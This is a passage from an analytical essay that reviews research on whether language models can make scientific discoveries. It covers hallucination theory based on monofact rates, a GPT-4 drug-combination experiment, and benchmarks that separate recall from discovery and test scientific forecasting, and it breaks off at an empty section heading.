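Cunningham illustrates the difference between knowledge-sharing and knowledge-creating models with three people who each have a speciality. A knowledge-sharing model matches the best of the three at every task, so it is more capable overall than any of them but never beats the specialist. A knowledge-creating model beats the specialist at some tasks. He sees the two kinds as ends of a continuum, and acknowledges that models trained on human judgement have sometimes exceeded it.

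If models mainly share knowledge, people should use them most for questions outside their own knowledge. Cunningham expects more use by people early in their careers, by lawyers with medical questions, and by programmers working in popular languages, which are better documented than private ones. He thinks the evidence fits these predictions.

Extra computation helps the second kind of model much more. One query to a knowledge-sharing model can tell a user what an expert would think. A hundred more will mostly repeat it, because the answer stops improving when it reaches the limit of what people know. With a verifier, further attempts remain useful. If a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%, and the verifier picks out the answer that works. Without a verifier, the user has 1,000 answers and can't tell which is right,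 so choosing one at random still succeeds only once in 1,000 times.

The reward can also be much larger. If a company spends $1 billion a year on computing, an algorithm that cuts the bill by 1% saves $10 million a year, enough to pay for a long search. Cunningham thinks it can be worth using billions of tokens on a single problem if the solution applies widely.

Cunningham suspects that only a few dozen problems deserve this treatment. Most of the questions people bring to a model are standard problems in another form. Many scheduling and planning problems, for example, reduce to the same logical form, and textbooks list the best known methods for solving it. The model translates the user's problem into the standard form and applies the textbook method. This takes little effort and often gives a new result by known methods. Improving the textbook method is far harder, but an improvement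 helps with every problem that reduces to the same form. Cunningham admits that the idea is speculative, and it fits computer science better than, say, ecology.

Cunningham also sketches an economy in which everyone makes the same good and the person with the best recipe hires all the others. Say there are 100 workers, the best recipe takes two days of labour per unit, and the second-best takes four. They make 50 units a day with the best recipe. If everyone learns that recipe from a model, they still make 50 a day, and the only change is that the person who alone knew it loses their profit. If a model finds a recipe that takes one day, output doubles to 100.

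The first half of the sketch is too pessimistic about shared knowledge. A nurse who learns a better treatment from a chatbot gives better care, and the inventor of the treatment could never have hired every nurse. Cunningham recognises that shared knowledge mostly helps people in their own work, but the sketch leaves this out. It does explain why new knowledge might not spread. The profit from a new recipe depends on how much better it is than the second-best, so whoever finds one has a reason to keep it to themselves. Cunningham expects AI companies to use their systems' discoveries themselves or license them to partners, rather than sell everyone access to the systems that make them.

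One problem with the division is that it is based only on how developers train a model, when a verifier can also check what a finished model proposes. A model trained entirely on human writing and human ratings could suggest a link like Swanson's, which a laboratory could then test.

### Drug pairs from GPT-4

Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, tried this with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but the experiment is still a clean example. The researchers came mainly from the University of Cambridge and Arctoris, a laboratory company.

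Researchers asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that would together harm MCF7, a standard line of breast cancer cells, while sparing a line of non-cancerous breast cells. At least one drug in each pair had to be a non-cancer drug. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, none of which included a cancer drug. The researchers found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, though other scientists had tested several of the drugs individually on the same cells.

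The laboratory gave each pair a synergy score, which is positive if the two drugs together do more than the stronger one does alone. Five of the 12 pairs had positive scores, and three scored higher than both of the established cancer treatments used as positive controls. The highest score was 4.83, for itraconazole, an antifungal drug, combined with atenolol, which treats high blood pressure. The better control scored 1.02.

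The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results, and it proposed four new pairs, three of which had positive scores. This is the same loop as before, with a laboratory as the verifier and a person giving the results back to the model.

The hit rates, three in 12 and then three in four, are less impressive than they look. GPT-4 chose the controls itself, and one of them scored −2.59, so the controls were easy to beat. The second rate also counts any positive score as a hit, whereas the first counts only pairs that beat the controls. Counting positive scores in both rounds raises the first rate to five in 12. By the second round, GPT-4 also had results showing which drugs had killed the cancer cells on their own. The samples are also small, and three successes in 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

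The main results also include no pairs chosen at random or by human experts. GPT-4 added nothing if random pairs of approved drugs would have done as well, but it saved a great deal of laboratory work if only one in 100 would have succeeded. The experiment did not measure this difference, which matters when there are many possible combinations and few can be tested. The retests offer some reassurance. The researchers repeated three of the pairs that had done well in the first round, and all three had positive scores again, though the top pair was not among them.

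GPT-4 wrongly explained the top pair by proposing that itraconazole would disrupt the cancer cells' membranes. Itraconazole does this to fungi by blocking ergosterol production, but mammalian cells don't make ergosterol. GPT-4 gave this fact correctly when the researchers asked it directly, so it had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. In the last round, it recommended three pairs for future experiments, one of which had already failed in the first round.

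Abdel-Rehim and colleagues argue that such errors, usually called hallucinations, can be useful in science because a laboratory can test a hypothesis whatever its origin. That seems right where tests are quick and inexpensive. When each test takes a year, a researcher needs some reason to believe a hypothesis before starting, and an explanation borrowed from fungal biology is a poor reason.

### Where the loop has nothing to climb

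The successes described so far all depended on a test that somebody could run, and often on one that a computer could run quickly. The fish-oil trial lasted 17 weeks, long enough for a computer running one test a minute to finish about 171,000. In medicine, ecology or economics, a loop might take months or years to produce each score, and for some questions nobody can run the experiment at all.

How much this slows AI down depends partly on the problem. Cunningham argues that nothing can replace new data if a subject is intrinsically complicated, with a great many factors that all matter separately. If a few underlying factors explain most of it, thinking harder about the existing data can achieve a lot. He points out that many subjects that looked complicated turned out to have a simple structure. But nobody can be sure beforehand which kind a subject is, and a forecaster who treats every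 subject as simple has already assumed that AI can make a lot of progress without new data.

The loop also needs partial successes to reward. In the earlier example, each 1% improvement helped by itself. Suppose instead that a program gets faster only when five changes are all present, and that each change has an independent 1% chance of appearing in a given proposal. Then only one proposal in ten billion contains all five. The others all get the same score as the original program, so the system has no way to favour a proposal that contains four of the five. A good language model would do better than chance because it could predict that the changes belong together. But then success depends on the model's judgement, and the verifier only confirms the result.

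New concepts are the hardest case. Somebody has to write the verifier, and that person doesn't have the concept yet.

In the nineteenth century, Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. A loop that scored proposals at the time by how well they predicted the orbit could have raised its score by adding an unseen planet near the sun, as some astronomers proposed. The planet did not exist, but the idea was easy to state in Newton's terms, and each adjustment to the planet's mass or position would have changed the score. Einstein's theory needed a different idea of what space and time are. A half-finished version of it would have predicted nothing and earned no score, so the score could not have guided the loop towards the full theory.

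The evidence to date is consistent with this objection. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025) judged in *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* that AI's impact on fundamental science, which they define as the discovery of new principles or laws, had so far been limited. AI systems have since produced many proofs and disproofs, but disproving a conjecture in geometry, for example, does not establish a new principle.

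Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, agree with much of this, though they are enthusiastic about AI in science. They borrow Stuart Kauffman's phrase "adjacent possible" to describe what the existing structure of knowledge makes reachable. They call AI superb at exploring it, but argue that human scientists at their best create new spaces of possibility by changing the terms in which scientists understand their field.

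So part of premise 2 still holds. Recombining known facts cannot replace an experiment that nobody has run, and no one has shown that a loop of this kind can produce a new concept. But this claim is much narrower than the original premise, and it does not imply that models will not make new science.

### How much of science is recombination

The usual reply to the claim that AI merely recombines existing ideas is that human scientists mostly do too. Jimenez and colleagues make this point in the same essay, placing "perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers" in the adjacent possible, as extensions, refinements and recombinations of what people can already think. If they are right, most scientists ordinarily do the same kind of work, and few people would conclude that those scientists make no discoveries.

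The reply can go further, because even the standard examples of new concepts drew on ideas already on record. As Jimenez and colleagues mention, Einstein took the language of general relativity from differential geometry, which mathematicians had already developed. On this view, a new concept may begin as a new combination that changes the meaning of the ideas it joins. The two grades would then differ in degree, and a system that kept getting better at combining ideas might eventually produce new concepts.

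The first half of this reply is a persuasive answer to anyone who thinks that recombination isn't real science. But "perhaps the overwhelming majority" is only an impression, and counting papers gives general relativity the same weight as a minor refinement of it. Papers that introduce new concepts could be one in 10,000 and still account for much of a field's progress, since those concepts create the possibilities that later papers explore.

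The second half of the argument is weaker. Einstein's use of recorded geometry shows that recorded parts can go into a new concept, but not how he knew which parts to use, or that a loop with a verifier would have chosen them. With hindsight, almost any idea can be described as a combination of earlier ones, so the claim is hard to refute but doesn't help much to predict what a model will do next.

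If most of science is recombination and AI can do it easily, plausible results will multiply much faster than the capacity to check them, which is the limit Weitzman described. Jimenez and colleagues think this has started. They write that AI-generated manuscripts are arriving faster than human reviewers can evaluate them, and they worry that false results will enter the literature and then become training data for later models. Google can test a scheduling algorithm by running it, but many fields have no comparable test and rely on referees who already have many other papers to read.

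## How much discovery the training data allow

When a language model produces a statement that nobody has recorded, the statement may be a discovery or a plausible falsehood, called a hallucination. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how much of each to expect by counting what the training data contain. Their theory extends an earlier theory of hallucination that uses a statistical method from the Second World War.

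### Counting what appears once

Good–Turing estimation is a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised it at Bletchley Park while breaking German Enigma ciphers.

Suppose a birdwatcher records 20 sightings: eight sparrows, five robins, four blackbirds, a heron, a kingfisher and a woodpecker. Three of the 20 entries are species that appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next bird will belong to a species not on the list is 3/20, or 15%. The reason is that if any one entry is covered up, its species is missing from the rest of the list only if it appears once, which is true of three entries in 20. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n observations, so 20 sightings give only a crude estimate.

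The same count works for facts in training data. A fact that appears exactly once is a *monofact*. If each document contains one fact, the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents. This rate estimates how often the next document would contain a fact not already in the data.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this to an idealised model whose training documents contain no errors. It considers "arbitrary" facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate which sandwich where last Tuesday. "Systematic" facts, such as 17 < 124,398, follow from rules, and there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

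Their result concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it gives a certain probability have that probability, on average, in the source of the training documents. Pre-training tends to produce calibrated models because it rewards accurate prediction.

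Suppose half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about half of future posts will describe a lunch that isn't in the data, so a calibrated model has to give about half of its probability to such lunches. It can't tell which of them will really happen. It therefore spreads that probability over an enormous number of plausible lunches, nearly all of them false, and about half of the lunches it describes never took place. In general,

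share of false statements ≥ μ − c − two small terms

where μ is the monofact rate and c is the calibration error, which runs from 0 for a calibrated model up to 1. At 99% confidence, one of the small terms is 7/√n, or 0.007 for a million documents. The other is negligible when possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model that has only been pre-trained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

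*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item of a film record from the item before it. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is half the slope one might expect from μ alone, but the bound subtracts calibration error, which also rose with the monofact rate.

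Kalai and Vempala stress that hallucination isn't inevitable. Developers reduce it after pre-training, though this makes models somewhat less calibrated. Miao and Kearns deliberately made a small language model, T5-Small, less calibrated by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times late in training, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. They warn that too much repetition might stop a model from learning general rules, such as how to add. In the extreme case, a model that only recites an error-free training set would never discover anything, although, as Kalai and colleagues note, it would never hallucinate.

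### A frontier of candidates

Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model could discover almost nothing. They assume that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and that there are at most e^−m true statements for every false one. If m is 10, there is at most one true statement for about every 22,000 false ones. If 20% of a model's outputs were unseen statements, at most about one output in 110,000 would be a discovery. No training method could improve on this, because the data don't indicate which unseen statements are true.

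In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) use "innovation" for any probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the assumptions, the training data contain only truths, so a falsehood always requires innovation. They show that innovation also brings falsehoods with high probability, and that collecting more data does not by itself remove them.

These assumptions suit statements about lunches better than statements about chemistry, where known compounds make some untried formulas far more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide statements into three groups. The first contains the statements in the training data. The second is a *frontier* of candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given those data. The third contains everything else, and the earlier assumptions still apply to it. Swanson's idea about fish oil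 and Raynaud's syndrome would have been a frontier candidate in 1986, because the literature supported it but did not settle it.

If a model's frontier statements have an average chance γ of being true, it can expect γ discoveries for every 1 − γ falsehoods. Since γ lies between α and β,

α / (1 − α) ≤ discoveries / frontier falsehoods ≤ β / (1 − β)

Uzunoglu and colleagues call this the discovery–hallucination exchange rate. With invented values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.30, frontier output ranges from one discovery for every 19 falsehoods to three for every seven.

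In this example, even the best candidate is more likely to be false than true. A model that stated only what was probably true would mention none of the candidates and make no discoveries. It could avoid this by labelling its guesses. If it gives a formula a one-in-ten chance and is right about the odds, it hasn't misled anyone, although the theory would still count a wrong formula as a hallucination. But Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model scores better by guessing.

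### The ceiling and the floor

The exchange rate gives the proportion of discoveries but not the amount, which also depends on how much of its output a model devotes to the frontier. The bounds on the amount use these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Monofact rate | 0.20 |
| c | Calibration error | 0.05 |
| α | Lowest chance that a frontier candidate is true | 0.05 |
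| β | Highest chance that a frontier candidate is true | 0.30 |
| ρ | Share of unseen output that falls outside the frontier | 0.50 |

Leaving out the terms that become negligible with enough data,

α(1 − ρ)(μ − c) ≤ expected share of discoveries ≤ β(μ + c)

About μ of a calibrated model's output goes to unseen statements, and miscalibration can add at most c. The ceiling is the case where all of that output goes to the frontier and every candidate has the highest chance, β. In the example, the ceiling is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. The floor is the case where miscalibration subtracts c, a fraction ρ of the remaining output misses the frontier, and every candidate has the lowest chance, α. In the example, the floor is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.00375.

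So 1,000 statements should contain between 4 and 75 discoveries. Half of the unseen output misses the frontier and is almost all false, so the overall odds are worse than the exchange rate, ranging from one discovery per 39 falsehoods to three per 17.

These bounds are wide. Doubling the monofact rate to 0.40 raises the floor to 0.00875 and the ceiling to 0.135, but the new range overlaps most of the old one. The theorems therefore allow more discoveries with more monofacts, but don't guarantee them. The range widens further for models that have lost calibration after pre-training. With c at 0.30, the ceiling in the example doubles to 0.15 and the floor drops below zero, so it rules nothing out.

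Both bounds also assume that the model never gives a frontier candidate and a training statement the same level of confidence. Uzunoglu and colleagues admit that nobody has a good way to measure α and β, so their experiments test whether discovery rises with the monofact rate, not whether it stays within the bounds.

### Tests on materials and DNA

The first experiment used the Materials Project, a public materials database. Researchers trained two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on entries from its November 2024 version. They then tested the models on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. Each model received a list of elements, some target properties and the crystal's geometry with the atoms' identities removed, and had to name the exact formula.

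The researchers built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Every set in a given stage was the same size, and training made one pass through each set. The first stage used 10,000 examples with bare answers, and the second used 4,000 with reasoning written by Claude Opus 5.

Discovery rose with the monofact rate for both models, after both stages, and with either one try or 16. With 16 tries per material, 21.3% of attempts succeeded at a monofact rate of zero, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%, so most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. In these tests the models were given the crystal geometry, a hint that a real discoverer might not have. Without it, the success rates were lower, at 13.9%, 15.3% and 20.6%, but the gain was almost the same.

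The absolute rates would look less impressive to a chemist, because the researchers counted a success if any of the model's 16 answers matched. When the model received only the list of elements, its 16 answers contained nearly 14 different formulas on average, and 13.9% of the sets included the recorded one. That is about one match for every 98 distinct formulas. Some of the other 97 may also be real materials, since the researchers counted only the recorded answer as correct.

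Some of these materials may also have been published before the database added them. Both untrained models predicted the test materials markedly less well than the training materials, which makes recall less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In the second experiment, on gene regulation, a model received a DNA sequence 200 letters long and had to find the single edit that would change the sequence's activity by specified amounts in three human cell lines. The data came out in October 2024, again after the models' cutoffs. Here a monofact was a sequence that shared no more than 150 letters with any other in the training set. Discovery again rose with the monofact rate in every setting.

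gpt-oss-20b recovered more materials when it reasoned more before answering, but training on more monofacts still gave an advantage. Repeated training removed that advantage: when the researchers ran the second stage three or five times over the same data, calibration error grew with the monofact rate, and discovery was roughly flat across monofact rates. Repetition helped at low monofact rates, but a single pass was best at high ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues take this as support for the theory, because calibration error lowers the floor. However, it also raises the ceiling, so the flat result is consistent with the theory but does not strictly follow from it.

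To test whether monofacts increased discovery only by making the training data more diverse, the researchers drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements and varied only how often each appeared. Discovery still rose as the monofact rate went from 0 to 40%, so the number of combinations can't be the cause. But heavy repetition of some combinations might also have contributed. At a rate of zero, every combination appeared twice, whereas at 40%, 4,000 appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each.

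Monofacts from another field helped the model discover materials only when it also trained on materials examples. When the researchers mixed DNA examples with materials examples, the model generally discovered more materials as the monofact rate of the DNA examples rose, though not at every step. When the model trained on DNA examples alone, it was much worse at finding materials, and their monofact rate made no difference.

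These results may not confirm the theory's account of why monofacts matter, partly because the researchers in the materials experiment counted combinations of elements rather than facts. Water and hydrogen peroxide have different formulas but count as the same combination, hydrogen and oxygen, so a training set could have a monofact rate of zero even if each formula in it appeared only once.

The theory also predicts that monofacts increase the share of unseen statements in a model's output, producing both more discoveries and more falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues found this on unused materials from the 2024 database. But on the 2025 materials, which supplied the main results, 98–99% of the output was unseen at every monofact rate, and extra monofacts replaced falsehoods with discoveries. The researchers explain that the newer materials differ too much from the training data for the theorem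 to apply. That is reasonable, but it means the theory does not explain this result, which is the most encouraging one. Perhaps a model that sees each combination only once has to learn more general chemistry.

### What follows for premise 2

In this theory, discovery depends heavily on recorded knowledge but can still go beyond it, contrary to Premise 2. The training data determine the monofact rate and how strongly the evidence supports each candidate. But a discovery is, by definition, a true statement that the data do not contain, and the ceiling on discovery is zero only in special cases. The experimental results are consistent with this, at least for the lowest grade of novelty. Of the test materials, 72.3% combined elements in ways that were absent from the training set, so the models could not have relied on a close match for those materials.

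The theory is less informative about the higher grades. As Das and Srivastava point out, Kalai and Vempala's framework has no independent notion of truth, and a "fact" is whatever the source of the documents could have produced. Uzunoglu and colleagues keep that definition, so a discovery in their sense is something that people would have written down sooner or later. This fits a test on materials added to a database ten months afterwards. Under the theory, a new concept that the source would never produce would count as a hallucination, even if it were right.

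Mathematics also fits the theory awkwardly. Under the theory, a statement counts as obvious rather than as a discovery if the training data already determine that it is true. Training data that include the axioms of mathematics determine every theorem provable from them, so even a theorem that takes decades to prove would count as obvious. The theory leaves out the work of deriving the theorem from the axioms, which is where a model that reasons would contribute most.

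It also covers only single statements drawn from a model, not a long search with a verifier. At the floor in the example, one statement in 267 is a discovery, but 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of including at least one. A verifier that takes little compute could then pick out any discoveries.

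## Experiments that separate recall from discovery

A model's correct answer to a scientific problem is hard to interpret unless someone has checked whether the model could recite it. Uzunoglu and colleagues guarded against recall by testing models on materials that entered a database after the models' training. Measuring recall and discovery on the same tasks is a more direct safeguard, and several recent studies do this or come close.

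### Laws in real and altered worlds

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu et al., September 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate recall from discovery. It tested each of fourteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. Each problem comes with real data and at least one published formula to describe the data.

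The researchers first measured recall. They showed each model the quantity to predict and the inputs, with their units and typical ranges, but no data. The model then tried five times to write down the standard formula. It counted as recalling the formula if at least three attempts had the right structure, whatever the constants. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all fourteen models, 61 by some, and 46 by none. Opus 5.5 recalled the most, but only 44.1%.

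In the "real" test, each model analysed the data in up to 30 turns and proposed a formula, which the researchers tried on data that the model hadn't seen. For measures of error, the score was

score = 1 − ½ × (error of the model's formula / error of the best published formula)

so a tie scores 0.5 and a perfect formula scores 1. The researchers counted any score above 0.52 as beating the published formula, which requires an error more than 4% smaller.

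In the "parallel" test, the researchers altered a published formula, for instance by adding a term, and hid the new law in a simulator with noise like that in the real data. The models started with no data, chose their own experiments and tried to work out the law's structure. Because the new law existed only in the simulator, reciting the published formula earned only half marks.

| Average over fourteen models | 11 formulas that all recalled | 46 formulas that none recalled |
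|---|---|---|
| Real data: beat the published formula | 12% | 36% |
| Real data: roughly tied with it | 49% | 16% |
| Real data: did worse (the remainder) | 39% | 48% |
| Altered world: found the published part | 92% | 61% |
| Altered world: found the whole law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

The first row is consistent with memory getting in the way of discovery, but the two groups of problems also differ in other ways that could explain the result. A model that remembers a formula may submit it and stop, which would explain the large share of ties on famous formulas.

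Models may have beaten the published formula more often on the unrecalled problems because those formulas left more room for improvement. Formulas tend to become famous because they fit well, while a little-known formula from an active field may still have a lot of error to remove. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recalled the Somigliana formula for gravity at different latitudes and only tied with it. Geodesists use that formula to define normal gravity on the standard model of the Earth, so there was probably almost nothing left to improve. No model could recall the published formula for the efficiency of industrial chillers, and there GPT-5.5 found a form that scored 0.81. The unrecalled problems weren't simply easier, since models also did worse than the published formula more often on them.

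The comparison doesn't adjust for how good each published formula already was, so it can't separate the effect of memory from room for improvement. It also includes only 11 famous formulas. GPT-6 beat four of those and 27 of the 46 unrecalled ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fairer test would compare models that recalled a formula with models that didn't, on each of the 61 formulas in between.

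The altered worlds come closer to a fair test because every hidden law leaves something to find. Models found the whole law equally often for famous and unrecalled formulas, but they had a head start on the famous ones because they almost always had the published part. Among attempts that had the published part, about one in seven found the whole law for famous formulas, compared with about one in five for unrecalled ones. This weakly suggests that memory discourages further search.

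The clearest case is the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to the concentration of the dissolved substance and the distance the light travels through the solution. All fourteen models could recite the law, and in the altered world they all found the textbook relationship, but none found the full hidden law. When a recalled law fits most of the data, little prompts a model to search further. Noise may also have contributed, since it could account for up to a tenth of the variation in the simulator's results, enough to mask a small extra term.

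Comparing models gives firmer evidence that recall and discovery are different abilities. GPT-6 recalled about as many of the published formulas as GPT-5.5 (33.9% against 34.7%), but its average score for finding hidden laws was higher (72.5% against 58.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9 to 19.7 points for the difference). Opus 5.5 recalled many more formulas than GPT-5.5 and did about equally well at finding hidden laws. GPT-6 also found the whole law in 39% of the worlds built on formulas that no model could recite.

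These discoveries are still modest. Huang and colleagues told the models which variables mattered, and choosing the variables is often a large part of the work. AI agents proposed the hidden laws, so the laws may resemble what a language model would guess first. A term added to an existing formula is also only a new result reached by known methods.

A formula can also fit the data better without being a discovery. On data about how gold captures neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max produced the best-fitting formula, but it had a second peak that does not appear in the data. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half.

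### Solutions nobody had published

Scientific laws suit this kind of test because a computer can compare two formulas. Most research problems have no such check and allow many solutions. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured separately whether a model solved a problem and whether its solution matched the published one.

The experiment used 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A model rewrote each abstract to state the problem without the solution. A solver model then wrote a method from what it had learned in training, without searching, and revised it after criticism from itself and a second model. Three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen-235B and Mistral-24B, served as solvers and critics. GPT-OSS-120B also judged the results, and a solution counted as a success if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for being feasible and complete.

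The models succeeded on more than 70% of the problems, but strictly matched the published solution less than 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign of real problem-solving rather than recall. The low match rate makes it unlikely that the models were reciting the published solutions, but they could have been reciting something else. For example, if the problem is unstable training, a model could recite a standard remedy from an older paper, which might well help without matching the new solution.

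The models did well when the solution used a familiar kind of method and badly when it needed an analogy from another field. Such a solution is a new combination, so these models' limit seems to have been just above the lowest grade of novelty. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the limit may have moved.

The main weakness is that nobody ran any of the solutions. Twenty AI researchers compared some of them with published solutions to problems from the following year's conference, without knowing which were which. Excluding ties, they preferred the models' solutions 73.5% of the time for solving the problem and 65.2% for originality, with no clear difference in feasibility. This advantage is surprisingly large, because the published methods had at least passed their authors' own experiments. It suggests that readers reward thorough descriptions, whether or not the method works.

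*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used many more judges. Language models generated hypotheses from puzzles in preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The researchers then invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate the hypotheses generated from their own papers. The 6,749 scientists who took part submitted 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, the chance of being true and their own willingness to pursue the idea.

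The judges were unusually well qualified because they had just worked on the same puzzles, but they already had their own answers and might have marked down good alternatives. There was only about one participant for every 18 preprints, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been over-represented. As in AInstein, the scientists rated the ideas but did not test them.

The scientists preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones. High ratings are therefore poor evidence of discovery, since a hypothesis can receive them for being close to what the field already believes. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any hypothesis from a model, however highly they rated its quality.

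Every model also proposed far fewer null hypotheses than people did. A null hypothesis is a claim that an expected effect is absent, for example that a promising drug makes no difference. Many important findings take this form, and a system that seldom suggests them won't lead many people to look for them. Training on published papers may be part of the reason, because journals have long favoured positive results. Bao and colleagues also found that the share of papers without null statements rose after ChatGPT's release, though the timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise.

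Their results on variety were more favourable to the newer models. Models without extended reasoning tended to produce similar hypotheses, while reasoning models' hypotheses were as diverse as human authors'.

Language models judged the hypotheses poorly. Their ratings clustered a little above the middle of the scale, and for novelty they strongly favoured hypotheses from language models. This casts some doubt on AInstein's success rate of over 70%, which depends on a language model giving scores of 4 out of 5. However, Mishra and colleagues report that their judge agreed well with human experts. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences outperformed leading models by up to 27%, so a model can learn scientific taste, at least in the sense of predicting what scientists will like.

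### Forecasting results after a cutoff

Forecasting is a stricter test than generating ideas, because a forecast usually has only one right answer. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. The results cover eight disciplines and come mainly from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and lists of prominent AI papers. Six models had to forecast whether a result would appear by a given date, which of four approaches would produce it, and when it would become public. They also had to propose an approach of their own.

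GPT-5.4 was the strongest of the six models overall. On results from after its training cutoff, it picked the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49.1% on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would have scored 50% and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. No model scored above 52.6% on these questions. GPT-5.4's predicted dates were on average nine and a half months too late.

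One question concerned a December 2025 paper on the receptor that morphine acts on. The paper reported that drugs favouring one step in the receptor's signalling could strengthen pain relief in mice without worsening the dangerous side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025, reasoning that such a narrow claim was unlikely to appear by then, which is sensible as a general rule. It chose a different mechanism as the most likely and dated the finding to November 2029.

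To find out how much of the problem was missing knowledge, Wu and colleagues repeated the test on 500 of the results with two kinds of web search. One was open, so a model could look up the result itself, and the other returned only material from before the cutoff. The table gives GPT-5.4's scores. The date score is 1 for the right month and loses about 10% of its value with each month of error, falling to about 0.5 at seven months.

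| GPT-5.4 | No search | Date-limited search | Open search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Results from before its cutoff (377)** | | | |
| Yes or no | 49% | 62% | 61% |
| Choice of approach | 85% | 94% | 97% |
| Date score | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| **Results from after its cutoff (123)** | | | |
| Yes or no | 53% | 49% | 55% |
| Choice of approach | 82% | 77% | 92% |
| Date score | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

For the later results, date-limited search helped little or not at all, while open search roughly tripled the date score. Date-limited search did help with the earlier results, so search seems to have helped when it could find the published answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed much the same pattern, but date-limited search somewhat improved DeepSeek R1's choice of approach on the later results, from 57% to 64%.

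Without search, GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on results from before its cutoff than on results from afterwards, even though it had probably seen some of the earlier ones in training. Whatever it had learned about those papers was of little use until a search gave it the text. This fits poorly with the idea that a model is a database of everything people have written.

Open search barely improved GPT-5.4's answers to the yes-or-no questions about later results, and one of the paper's examples suggests why. The test could pair each real claim with an altered version whose correct answer was "no". One altered question took a claim from a real paper about catalysts and added the condition that the metal particles were smaller than 2 nanometres. GPT-5.4 found the paper and answered "yes", overlooking the added condition. Models made a similar mistake on the altered riddles, giving the answer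 to the version they knew.

The altered questions are also CUSP's main weakness. An answer of "no" means only that the source paper didn't support the altered claim, which might still be true. Both the real and altered claims are so specific that even a very good forecaster might struggle to tell them apart in advance.

People did better, however, in a separate comparison on 100 AI results, where they and GPT-4o received the same evidence. They scored 73.0% on yes-or-no questions and 67.0% on the choice of approach, against 52.5% and 40.0% for GPT-4o. The researchers told participants to skip any result they recognised, but some may have partly remembered the results, and GPT-4o was already an old model. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the questions were answerable than that people still forecast science better than the best models.

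Models can often explain why an experiment should work, and *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations improve their forecasts. The test used 336 planned machine-learning experiments, each a small change to how a program learns from data. Models in the DeepSeek V4 family forecast the numerical effect of each change, with and without an explanation that a model had written beforehand.

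Ning and colleagues could not confirm that the explanations made forecasts more accurate. In 72 of the experiments, on predicting the activity of chemicals in toxicity tests, the average error was 0.0206 without an explanation and 0.0204 with one. The explanations did make forecasts more consistent, shrinking the gap between two forecasts of the same experiment by 64.5%. In a further test, error fell by 2.6 percentage points when a researcher wrote down the true mechanism, so the forecaster could use a good explanation when it had one. The experiments covered one family of models and small effects, and the researchers don't claim that such explanations never help.

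### Results without scientific reasoning

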